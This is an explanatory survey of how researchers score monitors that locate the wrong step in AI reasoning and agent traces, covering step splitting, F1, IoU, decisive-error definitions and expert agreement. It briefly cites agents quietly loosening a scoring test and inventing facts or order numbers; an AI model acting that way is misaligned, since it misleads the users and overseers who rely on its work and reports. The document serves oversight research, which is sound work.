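# Scoring Claims About Which Step Went Wrong in AI Reasoning and Agent Traces

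## Traces, steps and what a monitor claims about them

A large language model solving a mathematics problem writes a numbered solution or a chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. An AI agent, a model that can search the web, run code or use other tools, leaves a log of its actions. Any such record is a trace, and its units are steps. A monitor is any system that judges a trace, typically a second model that reads it and flags the steps that look wrong. To evaluate a monitor, researchers compare its flags with a reference label, an annotation of which steps are wrong, usually made by human experts.

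Suppose the monitor flags step 6 and the reference label is step 5. Exact-match scoring gives that claim zero, the same as a flag on step 12 or no flag at all. That seems harsh if step 6 only repeats the mistake in step 5, but about right if someone will keep everything before the flagged step, including the mistake, and redo the rest.

A step has no natural size, which is part of the difficulty. Solutions to mathematics problems usually divide at blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of 3,400 such solutions, found that some had a break after every short fragment while others ran several moves together in one long paragraph, so they had a language model re-divide the text before annotators saw it. In agent logs a step is often a turn. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied teams of agents in which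 exactly one agent acts at a time, and counted each action as a step. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, used larger steps. They grouped a search, its retries and its reworded queries into one span if they served the same local goal, which left about 12 spans per run. The distance meant by "one step off" therefore varies. In the failed web-search runs that Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected in *SearchAuditor*, a message averages nearly 900 tokens (word pieces), so the next message can begin a page later.

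There are also several kinds of monitor. Process reward models (PRMs) are trained to give each step a correctness score, commonly between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that some output the score directly, while others first write a critique of the step and derive the score from that. A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a solution step by step, and it needs no special training. Chain-of-thought monitors are language models that read another model's reasoning to oversee it, in the hope of catching cases where the output looks acceptable but the process behind it was not. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses mistakes in physics solutions as a harmless stand-in for such cases, since a correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning.

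Traces that reach the right final answer often contain errors, which checking only the final answer would miss. On the hardest problem set in PROCESSBENCH, annotators found an error in 51.8% of the solutions with correct final answers. Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of successful research runs.

### Who uses a located error

One user is the person training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a failed attempt makes its correct steps less likely along with its mistakes. A failed attempt can contain many correct steps. In those that *InT* (2026) examines, more than 60% of first errors came after step 50, according to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *My FAULT* (2026) replaces this equal credit with penalties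 on particular steps, chosen according to the model's diagnosis of its own failure.

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model names the first wrong step in its own failed solution, and training restarts from there. The prompt, nearly identical to one in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), includes an instruction to find the step where the reasoning first went astray and a warning against naming the one where the failure becomes visible. The warning matters because, if the first false claim is in step 5 and each retry keeps all the text before the flagged step, flagging step 6 leaves the false claim in every retry, while flagging step 4 only discards one good step.

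A developer debugging an agent has a different problem, which is the time it takes to read a run. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per run. The runs in Liang and colleagues' collection average 73.1 messages. For these, a language model first proposed regions where the error might lie, and annotators then confirmed, corrected or rejected them. A developer who will read the steps around the flagged one anyway loses little if the flag is one short step late.

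A monitor can also help a reviewer decide which parts of an agent's work to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors pick out the choices in a coding agent's work that its user ought to verify, and how well they locate the evidence. For example, an agent might quietly replace exact matching with a looser similarity test when scoring results. People don't reliably spot such things unaided. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a verbose list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so reviewers' sense of being helped is a poor substitute for checking what they find.

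### Detecting an error and locating it

Detection means judging whether a trace contains an error. Localization means naming the wrong step or steps. Monitors often detect an error but fail to localize it. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight monitors 237 physics solutions without the reference answers. Of the 107 solutions that contained an error, the monitors on average flagged 62% but correctly named the first wrong step in only 26%. They named a step that was too early in another 15% and too late in 21%. *PRISM-Bench* (2025), a visual-puzzle benchmark, reports a similar gap. One cause was that when only the final answer was corrupt, models tended to reinterpret the whole chain and blame earlier steps that were correct.

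The simplest claim about location is a single index. In PROCESSBENCH, a monitor must output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. Zhang and colleagues ask for an agent's name as well as a step. A richer claim is a set of steps, such as the list of all error spans that Wang and colleagues require, or a label for every step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels correct, neutral and wrong for each of an agent's actions.

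PRMs score each step, so comparing their output with a label requires a rule for turning the scores into a step index. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5. If a PRM gives steps 4, 5 and 6 the scores 0.81, 0.52 and 0.17, this rule picks step 6, but raising the cut-off to 0.6 would pick step 5. The choice of cut-off alone might explain the near miss in the opening question. Some PRMs also score the whole text up to a given step, rather than the step alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness this way, and on that definition a text that contains an error stays incorrect however many sound steps follow. A low score late in the trace therefore need not mean that the late step is itself wrong.

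Finally, a claim can identify a stretch of text without referring to steps. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific answers containing false statements, counts a claim as right if the characters it marks as the error overlap enough with the labelled ones. This avoids having to decide where to divide the text into steps, but requires a threshold for how much overlap is enough.

### One worksheet, four monitors

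An invented example illustrates the scores. A model answers a worksheet with four independent parts, and its answer has 12 steps, numbered from 1.

- Part (a) takes up steps 1 to 8. Step 5 makes a false claim, and steps 6 to 8 rely on it.
- Part (b), steps 9 and 10, is right.
- Part (c), step 11, is wrong, for reasons unconnected with part (a).
- Part (d), step 12, is right.

The labelled error steps are {5, 6, 7, 8, 11}. Steps 6 to 8 are included because they build on a falsehood, even if their algebra is valid. Fan and colleagues label agent runs the same way, carrying an error over to the steps that depend on it until the agent corrects it or moves to an independent subtask. Under the PROCESSBENCH rule, only step 5 would be labelled, and the mistake in part (c) would be left out.

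Four monitors read the worksheet. Monitor A flags {5}. Monitor B flags {6, 7, 8, 11}, which is every wrong step except the first, step 5. Monitor C flags {5, 6, 8, 11} and misses step 7. Monitor D flags all twelve steps.

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are on the labelled list, which for D is 5/12 = 0.417. Recall is the share of labelled steps that the monitor flagged, which for A is 1/5 = 0.2. It is easy to inflate either score at the expense of the other. University of North Carolina lecture slides on search engines describe the two extremes. A system that returns a single relevant document has perfect precision but almost no recall, while one that returns the whole collection has perfect recall but almost no precision. Monitor A is a milder version of the first system, and monitor D is a milder version of the second.

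The usual remedy is to combine the two in their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals and stays close to the smaller number. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For A this gives 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.333, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. PROCESSBENCH also reports an "F1", but its F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so it can't be computed from a single trace.

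Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap by dividing the number of steps two segments share by the number that at least one of them covers. The labelled segment in part (a) is steps 5 to 8 and B's flagged segment is steps 6 to 8, so the IoU is 3/4 = 0.75. *ReFACT* applies the same formula to characters and accepts a claim if the IoU is 0.5 or above. Computing IoU over all the flagged and labelled steps at once is also possible, but reporting it alongside F1 adds little, because F1 then equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both rank monitors in the same order.

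The last score is the first-error hit, which asks only whether the earliest flagged step is the earliest labelled one.

| Monitor | Flagged steps | Precision | Recall | F1 | Earliest flag | First-error hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 5 | yes |
| B | 6, 7, 8, 11 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 6 | no |
| C | 5, 6, 8, 11 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 5 | yes |
| D | 1 to 12 | 0.417 | 1.000 | 0.588 | 1 | no |

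B and C tie on F1 because each flags four of the five labelled steps and nothing else, and F1 weights those steps equally. But B missed the step that made the false claim, while C missed a step that only inherited it. A trainer who restarts from the earliest flag would therefore discard the false claim with C but keep it with B. The first-error score separates the two. However, it also gives A full marks, although A missed the unrelated mistake in part (c), and it scores B's near miss the same as D, which flags every step of every trace. F1 ranks D well above A, even though D's flags give a developer no information about where to look and A found the first error without raising a false alarm.

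The same reversal occurs with real monitors. Fan and colleagues score theirs by step accuracy, the share of all steps on which the monitor's label matches the human one, and by first-error accuracy. Among the five commercial models they ran without extended reasoning, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had the highest step accuracy (78.3%) and the lowest first-error accuracy (55.0%), though the next-lowest model was only slightly ahead at 55.2%. The gap was wider on the subset of multi-turn tool use, where Gemini again had the highest step accuracy (77.6%), but its first-error accuracy of 40.8% was nine points below the next-lowest model's. Across all 20 models the two scores mostly rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.90, and Gemini leads on both when it uses extended reasoning. The choice of score can therefore matter a lot when choosing between two good monitors, though it matters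 little for telling a strong monitor from a weak one.

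## Which step counts as the wrong one

The labelled list for the worksheet, {5, 6, 7, 8, 11}, comes from one of several rules that researchers use. Other rules, applied to the same text, give step 5 alone, steps 5 and 11, everything from step 5 onward, or even step 12, which contains no mistake. Some of these rules are based on whether a step is true or valid, and others on whether it made the attempt fail.

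### The earliest error

Under the most literal rule, used by Yeadon and colleagues, the target is the earliest numbered step that contains a false statement about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. The step counts even if the model later corrects the mistake or the mistake doesn't affect the answer. In the worksheet, the target is step 5. Yeadon and colleagues preferred this rule to naming the step most responsible for the final answer because that would also require a judgement about causes, which they expected to be less reliable.

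Zheng and colleagues also ask for the earliest error, but they count more things as errors. PROCESSBENCH annotators look for four kinds:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands an idea or the problem itself
- completeness errors, where it leaves out a condition or justification that it needs in order to be valid.

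The list is not exhaustive, and annotators may rely on their own expertise. The two rules agree on the worksheet but would give different results for a proof that states a true lemma in step 3, never proves it, and depends on it. Zheng and colleagues could count step 3 as a completeness error. Yeadon and colleagues do not treat an omitted derivation as an error in itself, so under their rule the proof might contain no error.

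Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error because they consider the correctness of later steps that build on it debatable. For example, suppose a step finds x = 2 when the right value is 3, and the next step concludes that 2x = 4. The algebra in the second step is valid, but its result is false for the problem.

The first wrong step may not be the first one that looks wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *THE ERROR YOU SEE IS NOT THE ERROR YOU MADE*, check whether the text before each step supports it and whether the step supports the one that follows. A step can pass the first check and fail the second. If step 5 of the worksheet misstated a condition in a plausible way, the target would be step 5, even though a reader might notice nothing until step 6 produced an impossible value.

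### Every wrong step

A benchmark that labels every step has to settle the debate about x = 2. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) settle it by looking at how a later step uses the earlier error. They label the later step correct if it only restates or organizes what came before, and wrong if it takes the error as a premise and uses it to advance the reasoning, for example to rule out an answer. Suppose an early step reports a dog's bark that is not in the recording, and a later step chooses an answer because of the bark. Both steps are labeled as errors about whether a sound exists, even though the later step's logic may be fine.

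Steps 6 to 8 of the worksheet rely on step 5, so this rule gives {5, 6, 7, 8, 11}. A rule of pure local validity, which counts a step as wrong only if it doesn't follow from the text before it, would give {5, 11}.

The treatment of steps after the first error affects many labels. Zhao and colleagues' 3,872 traces contain 23,497 steps, of which 9,693 are wrong. A trace has at most one first error, so at least 60% of the wrong steps follow another wrong step in the same trace.

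Their annotation prompt adds that a false claim counts as an error only if it appears in the answer or a later step on the way to the answer relies on it. A false aside that nothing depends on therefore counts as correct, whereas for Yeadon and colleagues it could be the target. The prompt presents this requirement as the PROCESSBENCH convention, but the definition that Zheng and colleagues give has a similar requirement only for missing conditions and justifications.

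*The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids the debate by labelling the text so far instead of the individual step. If y(t) is 1 when the first t steps contain an error and 0 when they don't, then

y(t + 1) ≥ y(t).

For the worksheet, y is 0 up to step 4 and 1 from step 5 to step 12. Steps 9, 10 and 12 are right, but they are labeled 1 because any text that ends with one of them also contains step 5. The number 5 determines all twelve labels, so they carry no information about the separate mistake in part (c). That loss matters little in the case the definition is meant for, a derivation where each step depends on the one before, but it matters more in a worksheet with independent parts.

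Here are the F1 scores of the four monitors from the worksheet, whose flags stay the same throughout, against each of these labels:

| Target | Steps labelled wrong | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest error only | 5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.154 |
| Wrong steps, inherited errors excluded | 5, 11 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| Wrong steps, inherited errors included | 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 | 0.333 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.588 |
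| Any text containing an error | 5 to 12 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

Every monitor comes first or ties for first in at least one row. D, which flags every step of every trace, comes first in the last row. A careful evaluator would not compare flags on steps with labels on stretches of text, but the mistake is easy to make because both can be lists of twelve zeros and ones.

### The step that caused the failure

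With agents, researchers usually want to know why a run failed, and a run can contain many mistakes that did not contribute to the failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a decisive error as a mistake without which the run would have succeeded.

Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if

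Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the target is the earliest of them.

Whether an error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the replaced action. Suppose the worksheet fails unless all four parts are right, and correcting a step changes only the steps that rely on it. Correcting step 5 then fixes part (a) but leaves part (c) wrong, while correcting step 11 leaves part (a) wrong. The worksheet fails either way, so on this reading it has no decisive error, even though it contains two obvious errors.

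Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests that everything after the correction goes right. In that case, correcting step 5 also prevents the mistake in step 11, so step 5 is the target. But if every later step goes right, correcting any mistake made while success was still possible would make the run succeed, even if the agent had noticed and repaired that mistake two steps later. Taken literally, the earliest decisive error is therefore usually the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues clearly intend something narrower, because they point out that not every mistake leads to failure. Their annotators had to pick the most severe of several mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues concede that severity can be subjective.

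*HPFA* (2026) uses a third version, in which the model regenerates the rest of the run after the replacement. The result for the worksheet would then depend partly on whether the model happens to slip again in part (c).

*LongRCA Bench* (2026) changes the definition by excluding errors that an agent repaired before the end of the run, as well as steps that only carry out or expose an earlier error. When one agent instructs another, the target is the instruction if it already contains the error, and the second agent's step only if that agent introduced the error. In one of the benchmark's cases, a single agent output contains five hotel records, numbered as steps 73 to 77, which all treat nightly prices as totals for two nights. The label is step 73, so a monitor that named step 74 would miss an exact match even though it found the same error in the same output.

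When several steps qualify as decisive errors, *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each step explains the failure, along with the evidence for it, so it can select a later step rather than the earliest.

### The point of no return

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the target step in its benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. This step, t*, is the smallest t such that every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t ends in failure.

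The step that makes failure inevitable can be many steps away from the decisive error, though the two sound similar. If everything after a correction goes right, every mistake made while success is still possible is decisive. Zhang and colleagues use the earliest of these mistakes, while the formula for inevitability selects the last, after which the run can no longer succeed.

In the worksheet, suppose the model can revise any part until it hands in its answers. It can still recover after steps 5 and 11, so failure becomes inevitable only at step 12, where it stops, even though step 12 itself is correct. If the model instead submits each part as it finishes, failure becomes inevitable at step 8, where it submits the wrong answer to part (a).

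Chen and colleagues avoid most such results by considering each component's role. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that is supposed to catch such errors misses it. They hold the verifier responsible because the system could still recover until the verifier failed. This judgment depends more on the verifier's role than on the formula, since some later agent might still have caught the error. Nobody has the role of checking the worksheet, so on this principle responsibility would presumably return to step 5.

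Nobody can examine every feasible continuation of a long run, so people training PRMs often have a model continue from each step several times and record how often it reaches the right answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* objects that this score depends on what happens later, not on whether the step is correct. A strong model might recover from the false claim in step 5 nine times out of ten, which would give step 5 a score of 90%.

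### Where the definitions disagree

Labeling rules differ on whether an error counts if the model makes it while exploring an approach it later drops. Yeadon and colleagues don't penalize a model for exploring, such as when it applies conservation of energy correctly, finds that it doesn't help, and moves on. But if the model applies the principle incorrectly before moving on, they count that step as the first error. Zhao and colleagues would label the same step correct as long as nothing later relies on it. LongRCA Bench excludes the step if the agent repaired it.

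Errors of this kind are common in agent runs. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.62 per run. Each run had one critical error, which Qi and colleagues define much as Zhang and colleagues define the earliest decisive error. Of the other 331 errors, the agent later repaired 61.9%, while 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% stayed in place but affected nothing, like a miscount of search results that no later decision used. Because agents repair so many of their errors, the first mistake in a failed run is a poor guide to why the run failed.

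**Two errors can cancel.** Suppose a solution drops a minus sign in step 3, drops another in step 6, and reaches the right answer. Both earliest-error rules pick step 3, while a rule that labels every wrong step marks both. Neither step is a decisive error, because the solution succeeded, and *ReCast* (2026) explicitly states that a successful trace has no root cause. Correcting only one of the slips and carrying the change through would make the answer wrong.

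Yeadon and colleagues' collection includes 24 solutions with a right answer and a real error in the reasoning. They name cancelling errors as one way this can happen. These cases matter most for chain-of-thought monitoring, but definitions based on the outcome exclude them.

Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a solution misreads a premise and later makes an unrelated mistake. In the problem, a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the solution uses 2R from then on. Step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement, which determines the numerical answer. The first error is step 2, but someone who wants to know why the number came out wrong would rather hear about step 7. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, both steps could count, since later steps use the false height.

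Labeling rules can disagree when a later step could still have repaired an earlier error. Suppose an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Under an earliest-error rule, the wrong step is the one that invented the fact. LongRCA Bench also labels that step, provided the invention was decisive, because the verifier only passed on an existing error. Chen and colleagues label the verifier's step. A developer could reasonably act on either answer, by making the first agent more careful or by making the check stricter, but a monitor that names one step scores zero if the label names the other.

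Zheng and colleagues can count a missing justification in written mathematics as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues do not. Omissions by agents are harder to judge. An agent may look up a customer's details, write a polite message and stop without doing what the customer asked, even though no step was false or harmful.

### Failures without a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often agent failures have a decisive step at all. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop by looking things up in a database and changing it. Success depends only on the final state of the database, so a program can look for the decisive step without a human judge:

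1. Apply the reference solution's changes to a fresh database and record the result as the target state.
2. Replay the failed run up to some step, apply the reference changes that remain, and check whether the database reaches the target state.
3. Repeat this for every possible stopping point. The decisive step is the one where the answer turns from yes to no.

If the agent cancels a booking that the customer wanted to keep, none of the remaining reference changes will restore it, so the cancellation is decisive. In one real run, by contrast, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation, so the reference changes would still have worked at the end. Naagarajan and Streif call runs like this omissions. By convention, the label goes on the step where the agent gave up, which is either the transfer or the last step in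 which it used a tool.

Of 596 failures, 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could verify. The rate was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. In the other 530, the label marks where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end of the run, so a rule that always names the last step can score well on this kind of data.

A run can contain an obvious mistake and still have no decisive step. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an order number it had made up. The system replied that no such order existed, and the agent soon gave up. Making up the number was clearly an error, but the rejected call presumably left the database unchanged, so the agent could still have reached the goal.

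The 11.1% figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate. All 596 failures came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that succeeded in only 64 of 660 attempts and mostly failed by giving up. When Naagarajan and Streif applied similar tests elsewhere, the share of failures with a verified decisive step was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 7.6% for a coding agent that repairs software.

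The coding result also depends heavily on how the measure is defined. Naagarajan and Streif got 7.6% by applying the reference repair after each step and checking whether the code then passed its tests. When they checked only whether the reference patch could still be applied, 52.4% of the failures counted as unrecoverable.

Their decisive step also differs slightly from the one Zhang and colleagues define. It is the step after which the reference changes can no longer reach the goal. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the transfer to a human would be decisive, because replacing it with the missing reservation change and continuing correctly would make the run succeed. So many of the 530 omissions may have a decisive error by that definition, even though no step in them put the goal out of reach. The replay test can also mark a step as decisive when the agent could still have undone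 the damage, because it never tries actions outside the reference solution.

### Whether a single label can be right

For In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, the trouble lies in asking for one step in the first place. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To call an agent's step a mistake is to compare it with what the agent should have done.
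2. Many tasks allow several good ways of proceeding.
3. Judges who have different ways in mind will fault different steps. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code.
4. Neither the task nor the log settles which way was the right one.
5. A single label therefore records one reasonable view, and scoring against it marks other reasonable views as wrong.

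Three experts in a study by In and colleagues independently labeled every step of 289 runs, gave their reasons, and described what the agent should have done. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure. The researchers kept these disagreements and ranked the steps by the share of experts who faulted them, so a step that all three faulted comes first and a step that only one faulted is still on the list.

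A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, is that a failure can have more than one cause. In TRAIL, another collection of agent traces, people labeled each stretch of text that contains an error. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one such stretch in 81.1% of its 143 traces, with an average of about four. *SIRCA* (2026), a method for finding the causes of agent failures, returns a set of steps. Its optional stage for reducing the set to one step exists only because some benchmarks require a single answer.

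The usual reply is that a fixed rule does produce a single step, because if the rule determines which steps are errors and there is at least one, one of them comes first. *ReCast* explicitly calls the earliest decisive error unique "by definition". Yeadon and colleagues' rule also avoids the first premise of In and colleagues' argument, because whether a body fell from R or from 2R doesn't depend on which method the judge would have used to solve the problem.

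Disagreement among experts doesn't prove that there are several right answers. In and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no guidance about which perspective to take, so a shared rule might have reduced the disagreement.

I find the reply convincing for derivations, where steps make claims that are true or false.

The argument is weaker for agents. A search query is neither true nor false, so whether it was a mistake depends on what the agent should have done instead, which brings back the first premise. Nor does the fact that a rule picks out a single step show that a developer should start there, since *DeFA*'s preference for the most direct explanation also picks out a single step, sometimes a different one. When the error is an omission, there may be no wrong step, so a benchmark that requires a step number has to assign one by convention.

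## Why the location of an error is often uncertain

People who agree on which kind of step counts as wrong can still disagree about the step's number, which depends on how the text was divided and who read it. Dividing the text differently could move the false claim in the worksheet from step 5 to step 3 without changing a word. Two careful experts could also read the same 12 steps and disagree, with one naming step 5 and the other step 6.

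### Where one step ends

The most common rule splits a trace at every blank line. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) adopted it in *TRACES*, a method for stopping a model's reasoning early, after finding no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is. Models already tend to put blank lines between thoughts. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human annotation of an earlier dataset suggests these breaks often match changes of subgoal, but also that there are few direct tests of splitting rules.

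The other ways of dividing a trace into steps also have drawbacks. Asking the model to number its steps, as Yeadon and colleagues did, makes the boundaries depend on the model. An agent's log has natural boundaries between turns, but one turn can be a single click and the next a page of planning. A fixed budget, such as 200 tokens per step, makes the steps equally long but can split an equation. According to Belkhiter and colleagues, cutting where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain can also split an equation. That method also requires access to the model's internals. Single sentences are too short for mathematics, where one step of reasoning often takes several sentences.

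Blank lines can also separate text that belongs together. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trains monitors to reason before they judge a step, shows a solution in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. If the equation is false, a monitor that flags the introduction is one step off. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models judge the same trace, cuts at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This rule would keep the introduction with its equation, but would also join the equation to the next paragraph if the equation has no full stop. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cuts at every line break and then merges the pieces, using opening words that often signal a new move.

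Xiong and colleagues instead use a language model to divide solutions into steps. Under their rules, each step follows a continuous line of reasoning and serves one purpose, such as setting up an equation or carrying out one self-contained calculation. A new step begins when the solution enters a new phase, for example when it turns from solving for a variable to checking the answer. Llama-3.1-70B divided each training solution eight times, and the researchers kept only the versions that reproduced the original text exactly. They then trained smaller models to mark steps this way while generating solutions. The average solution went from 9.6 steps to 6.0 for one model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for another, though the solutions became slightly longer in tokens.

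*SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives its segmenting model almost the opposite instructions. The model must not merge similar steps and must create a new step whenever the trace repeats an idea. A passage that derives a value, restates it and derives it again could be one step under the first set of rules and three under the second. *Reasoning Jury* avoids segmenting models because their cuts of a long trace vary from run to run and because they may alter the wording.

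Zheng and colleagues accepted that risk for PROCESSBENCH because uneven steps would have made consistent annotation hard. They replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert blank lines between steps without changing the content. The model altered fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they removed those whose final answers had changed. The resulting steps are more even, but another model might have put the breaks elsewhere, and many reference labels would then have different step numbers.

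How a solution is cut into steps can also affect how well a monitor learns. Xiong and colleagues trained small monitors on solutions cut at blank lines and on solutions cut by their own rules, then tested them on PROCESSBENCH. With reinforcement learning, cutting by their rules raised the average score from 32.4 to 36.1 under one way of labelling the training steps and from 31.0 to 36.2 under another. With ordinary supervised training, it made almost no difference (27.5 against 27.2, and 23.9 against 24.1).

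### The worksheet in six steps

Suppose someone merges the worksheet's 12 steps in pairs, so steps 1 and 2 become step 1, steps 3 and 4 become step 2, and so on. A merged step counts as wrong if either half was wrong, and as flagged if the monitor flagged either half. The first error is now in step 3, which contains the old steps 5 and 6. Monitor B's earliest flag was on the old step 6, one step late, but after the merge it is on the same step as the error.

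Pairing steps doesn't always put B's earliest flag in the same group as the first error. If step 1 stands alone and the pairs are 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on, with step 12 left over, the first error is in the third group and B's earliest flag is in the fourth.

| Monitor | F1, original 12 steps | F1, pairs from step 1 | F1, pairs from step 2 | First-error hit under each cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.400 | yes, yes, yes |
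| B | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.857 | no, yes, no |
| C | 0.889 | 1.000 | 1.000 | yes, yes, yes |
| D | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.727 | no, no, no |

B has a perfect score under one pairing and a lower score than it started with under the other, so the score depends on where the breaks fall as well as how many there are. Both pairings hide C's failure to flag step 7, because each merges step 7 with a step that C flagged. A finer cut would make near misses look worse. If every original step were split in two, an error in the first half of step 5 would be three steps away from a flag on the second half of step 6.

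A benchmark that divides each trace into the same steps for every monitor avoids the most obvious unfairness, but it still favours some monitors over others. Long steps help a monitor that tends to place the error slightly too late, because its answer may still fall within the correct step, but they don't help one that places the error far away.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows how an apparently harmless rule for splitting solutions into steps can exclude problems for one model but not another. Cochran sampled five continuations after each step and measured how much their answers varied, to test whether a steady fall in that variation predicts a correct answer. The rule, registered in advance, split each solution at blank lines into at most 8 steps. Cochran excluded problems with fewer than two usable steps, because a single measurement can't show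 a fall. Of 1,319 school mathematics problems, this excluded none for a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 but 185 (14.0%) for Mistral-7B.

This happened because the prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, while the rule for separating steps looked for blank lines. A model that followed the instruction literally therefore appeared to have written one long step. The median Mistral solution had 2 steps under the blank-line rule and 8 when split at every line break. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does use blank lines, the medians were 7 and 25. Cochran calls the mismatch a defect in the study's protocol.

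The limit of 8 steps caused a different problem. About half of Qwen's solutions to harder problems reached it, and any remaining text went into the last step. In a benchmark of errors, every mistake in that text would have the same step number.

Step counts for agents vary too. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, includes runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents under a central coordinator. Chen and colleagues point out that these runs have almost 80 steps by the benchmark's count but average only 28.8 calls to a language model, partly because the benchmark divides the choice of the next speaker into several steps. A prediction that is three steps off may therefore be only one model call off. Xiong and colleagues found that long-reasoning models produce more than 150 steps per solution when steps are separated by blank lines, with only about 30 tokens in each step.

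### Experts reading the same steps

Experts can disagree about which step is wrong even when the division into steps is fixed. PROCESSBENCH's annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed a proficiency exam, but they hesitated so much over competition problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if no three did. Overall, they discarded about 30% of solutions.

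The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three experts agreed.

| Problem set | Average steps in solutions with an error | Agreement, solutions with an error | Agreement, solutions without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

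Across all four sets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions that were kept. Roughly 30% were discarded, so the experts agreed on only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

The experts agree less often on solutions with an error, partly because they have to agree on which step is wrong as well as on whether there is an error. Longer solutions also have more steps to disagree about. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the experts agreed less often on Omni-MATH solutions than on OlympiadBench solutions, which are slightly longer.

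In a pilot for their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, but on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64.3%, so in about a fifth of comparisons the two annotators chose adjacent steps. A monitor that picks a step next to the labeled one may therefore be doing no worse than a second physicist would.

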